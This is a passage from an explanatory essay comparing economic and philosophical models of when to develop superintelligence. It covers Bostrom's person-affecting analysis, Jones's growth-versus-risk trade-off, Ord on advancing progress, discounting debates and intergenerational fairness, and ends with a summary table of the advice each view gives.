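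Discounting lengthens the wait in this table because most of a 1,400-year life lies in the distant future, so discounting it leaves less to gain from a risky launch. But discounting can shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better, because impatient people want the improvement sooner. If life would be ten times as good and the risk falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate cuts the best wait from about nine years to about four.

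The model's constant death rate overstates the harm of delay. It implies that 2.5% of people now alive, or about 200 million, die in the first year. The real figure is 62 million, about 0.75%, because most people are still far from old age. With m₀ set to 0.75% and risk falling 10% a year, the highest risk at which an immediate launch is best drops from 19% to about 6%. Even so, on this view, waiting 20 years to halve a 20% risk is worse than launching at once. Launching at once gives people 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years on average, while waiting would give about 1,070 if a sixth of them died during the wait.

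Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. Progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause there for some months or a few years, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario where the system would normally arrive in five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years away. The advice depends on a late burst of safety progress that nobody has yet observed. Gan's comparison favoured an earlier pause.

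If researchers can test the finished system, the length of the pause should depend on the results. Repeated passes are a reason to launch sooner, and repeated failures are a reason to keep working. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He leaves out future generations, and he warns that a badly designed pause could move AI development into military programmes or become permanent. He thinks a leading company that used some of its lead to pause would avoid many of these problems, because the pause would end when a rival caught up. But he notes that current leads last only a few months.

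### Who gains, and what people want

Life expectancy is an average, and the gains may not reach everyone. If superintelligence gave 1,400 years to one person in ten and nothing to the rest, average life expectancy would rise to 176 years, and the formula would allow a 77% risk. Nine people in ten would face that risk for no benefit. In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of people killed. By that measure, a launch that killed 96% of humanity and gave the survivors 1,400 years each would count as an improvement, since 4% of 1,400 is 56, which is more than the current 40. Most people would call this mass murder, which shows that a rise in the average cannot by itself justify a launch.

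People also differ in how much they stand to lose. If the launch added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 60 years left should accept a risk of at most 25%, while someone with eight years left could accept 71%. The old, the sick and the poor therefore have more reason to favour an early launch. Bostrom adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the date forward. However, this assumes the worst off would receive the treatments.

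The model leaves out possible outcomes of both launching and waiting. It counts a failed launch as death, but a system that kept people alive in permanent servitude could be worse. Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence, which Bostrom shows would make longer waits reasonable. If other treatments were about to slow ageing by 90%, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait than during a ten-year wait now. But he does not estimate how likely such treatments are, which matters a great deal to anyone under 40.

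A further objection is that living people care about more than their own lifespans. Many want their grandchildren to have children, or want humanity to continue. Even a modest concern of this kind would justify a longer wait. In the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations could wait about 20 years instead of nine. The risk at launch would then fall from 19% to 6%.

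Häggström doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in return for living to 1,000. He calls it paternalism to impose such a gamble on them on the grounds that they misjudge their own interests. He also faults Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Bostrom has answered that he examines the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complex morality. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means that nobody should take his launch dates as advice.

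### Trading extinction risk for growth

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers how much existential risk that could justify. The simplest version of his model appears in Jones's 2023 working paper *The A.I. Dilemma*. Using advanced AI for T years multiplies consumption by exp(gT), and the chance of surviving is exp(−δT). One more year of use raises consumption by g but puts a fraction δ of all future life at risk. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, society should continue until

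v = g/δ

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates and average consumption is about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If AI produces 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, g/δ is 10. People should therefore use it until they are rich enough for v to rise from 6 to 10. When that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

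| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all for any of the three values of γ. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the result is to the level of risk. He also points out that v is lower for poor people, who would gain more from extra income and might accept risks that the rich would refuse.

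When γ is 2, even infinite wealth adds little to well-being. On Jones's scale, an average American's well-being is 6 a year and the highest possible level is 7, so it would be rational to accept an existential risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or 14%, in exchange for unlimited income. Longer life isn't limited in this way, because doubling someone's lifespan doubles the number of years they can enjoy. Jones therefore finds that people might accept large existential risks if AI greatly reduced mortality, even if they would refuse the same risks for more income.

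Life extension is less valuable on the impersonal view, though. A world of ten billion people who each live for 1,400 years contains no more years of life per century than one in which ten billion people live for 70 years and their children replace them. Longer lives increase the total value only if the population grows or the years are better. This is a large part of why Bostrom's two papers reach such different conclusions.

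Such models are also easy to get wrong. Tom Houlden added pauses to Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024). In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause was the best choice.

Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk a planner acting for everyone would accept. In the April 2026 revision of their paper, they assume that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and that the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. The planner accepts up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction if γ is 1, but only up to 0.28% if γ is 1.5. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after AI took over.

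The 0.28% depends on how far present consumption is above the level at which life would be no better than death. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that they set it at about 47,000 times that level, where people have almost nothing left to gain from being richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation puts it at only about nine times that level. Replacing 47,000 with nine in the same formula gives a limit of about 21%. Growiec and Prettner's finding that a planner should tolerate almost no risk is therefore much less secure than their tables suggest.

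Growiec and Prettner's case for spending on safety is stronger. With γ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Using nine instead of 47,000 lowers this only to about 70%. They also doubt that anyone can infer humanity's attitude to extinction from the risks individuals take, because a person who dies may leave children behind, whereas extinction leaves nobody. The few politicians and executives who decide whether to build AI may also be unusually willing to take risks.

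### Whether earlier progress is a gain

Jones's planner trades safety for growth, whereas Toby Ord asks whether faster progress is good even when it doesn't change the chance of catastrophe at each stage. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, he imagines a burst of progress that moves science, the economy, institutions, morals and everything else ahead by one year. Whether this is a gain depends on what eventually ends humanity.

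Suppose humanity has ten years left and the quality of life rises from 1 in the first year to 10 in the last, for a total of 55. If an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, advancing progress by a year removes the year at 1 and adds one at 11, which raises the total to 65. If humanity will instead destroy itself with an invention it reaches after the year at 10, advancing progress also brings that invention a year closer. The year at 1 is lost and nothing is added at the end, so the total falls to 54. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

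Historians of progress can show that it has improved life so far, but not which kind of ending lies ahead. Ord does not claim to know either, and he does not argue for stopping progress. Even if progress brings the end nearer, a civilisation that advances may do far better than one that stands still.

Speed changes the chance of survival in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, so the stakes are much larger than in Ord's second case, where humanity reaches the fatal invention at any speed. The year lost in Ord's case is a tiny part of a long future, while a ten-year leap in the model raises the chance of having that future by 0.7 percentage points. If going faster made each step riskier, the loss could be as large as this gain. On the impersonal view, the effect of speed on survival therefore matters far more than whether good things arrive a year early.

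### Discounting later generations

Many economists also give well-being less weight simply because it comes later, a practice they call pure time preference. In Ord's second case, the faster path looks better under a 10% yearly discount because it raises the total from 30.3 to 32.5, even though people lose a year. Ord objects that this amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

The best-known dispute about pure time preference concerns climate change. Economists usually set the discount rate for consumption with a formula from the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

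discount rate = ρ + η × growth

Here ρ is pure time preference, and η reflects how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government set ρ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at about 1.3%, for a rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus preferred a ρ of 1.5% and an η of 2, which gives a rate of 5.5% with 2% growth. Preventing $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate, but only about $4,700 at Nordhaus's. Much of their disagreement over how quickly to cut emissions came from their choice of discount rate.

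Stern argued that when a person is born doesn't matter morally. His 0.1% rate of pure time preference represents the yearly chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy the benefit. Nordhaus replied that discount rates should fit how people actually save and invest. He also described a climate problem that would cost 0.1% of consumption every year from 2200 onwards. On Stern's assumptions, people today should pay up to 56% of a year's world consumption to prevent it. This is a serious objection to asking a poorer generation to make huge sacrifices for a richer one. But pure time preference is a crude way to limit those sacrifices, because it also discounts deaths. At 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

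For AI, the choice of ρ can matter as much as the choice between the impersonal and person-affecting views. Without discounting, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a ten-million-year delay. If ρ is 1.5%, raising the chance of a good future by a hundredth is worth a delay of only about eight months, so even someone who counts every future person can favour developing AI quickly.

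### When remote stakes decide everything

If future lives are not discounted, the far future can outweigh everything else. In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. A millionth of one percent of that is 100 million. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he would be very uneasy if politicians took this literally, since it could seem to justify killing a million people for a tiny gain in safety.

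Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a broader criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that much research on existential risk relies on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines total utilitarianism, a belief in a vast human future in space, and the hope that technology will transform human nature. Defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of that future assumes these values, which most people may not share. Cremer and Kemp also worry that a small and unrepresentative group could use enormous imagined stakes to justify dangerous policies, such as constant surveillance. They want researchers to study extinction separately from any ideal future, and the public to have more say over which risks to run.

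Utilitarians can reply that future people have no vote, so a democracy may neglect them. Häggström's uneasiness about both Bostrom's 2013 claim and his 2026 paper suggests a better response, that no single calculation should decide the matter. Nobody can tell whether a policy lowers existential risk by a hundred-millionth or raises it by as much, so such tiny numbers are a poor basis for real sacrifices.

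The case for basic safety work does not depend on counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley estimate that spending $400 billion could cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves about eight million people now alive on average, at roughly $50,000 each. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. People who disagree about future generations can therefore agree on this spending, even if they still disagree about whether to delay AI development.

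### Who should bear the cost of a transition

Some generations bear the harms of changes that mostly benefit others. British workers gained little during the first decades of industrialisation, while their grandchildren became much better off. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism could require excessive sacrifices from early, poor generations for the sake of later, richer ones. He proposed that people choose how much each generation saves as if they did not know which generation they belonged to.

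Asking what people would choose if they didn't know when they would be born does not clearly favour either speed or delay in AI. They would refuse to let one generation risk the existence of all later ones for its own chance of a longer life. If five generations in turn each took a 20% risk of extinction, humanity would have only a 33% chance of surviving. But they would also refuse a rule under which the sick must always wait, since each generation could leave the next with the same burden.

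Governments can spread some of the burden by borrowing to pay for safety research, so that richer descendants repay part of the debt, and by taxing the gains from AI to support workers who lose their jobs. But they cannot compensate people who die during a pause in AI development. A pause would therefore be fairer if governments also spent more on ordinary medical research and made the results available to everyone.

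### What each view advises

The table shows how the advice changes with the view of value and the kind of risk. Throughout the third column, the risk of a launch starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The first, second and fifth rows also assume that humanity faces a state hazard of 0.1% a year, which a successful launch would end. On the impersonal view, the best launch date gives humanity the highest chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

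| View of value | State risk from standing still | Step risk that research reduces | Step risk that never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally, whenever they live | Speed up if later technology is safer | Wait about 38 years, until the risk is 0.9% | Build only if nothing else can end the state risk |
| Everyone counts, with a pure discount rate of 1.5% | Speed up, but give little weight to dangers centuries away | Wait about 13 years, until the risk is 13% | Build if the gains over the next few generations outweigh the risk |
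| Only existing people count, and they could live for 1,400 years | Speed up, because ageing and disease also kill | Wait about 9 years, until the risk is 19% | Build if the risk is below about 97% |
| Only existing people count, and they would gain 20 years | Speed up if safety would come within their lifetimes | Wait about 20 years, until the risk is 6% | Build if the risk is below about 33% |
| Everyone counts, with a 1.5% discount rate, but AI brings only higher incomes (γ = 2) | Speed up if growth pays for safety | Wait roughly 30 years, until the risk is 2–3% | Build if the risk is below about 14%, even for unlimited income |
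| Nobody may impose the gamble without broad consent | Reduce known dangers by publicly agreed means | Wait until the public accepts the remaining risk | Do not build without that consent |
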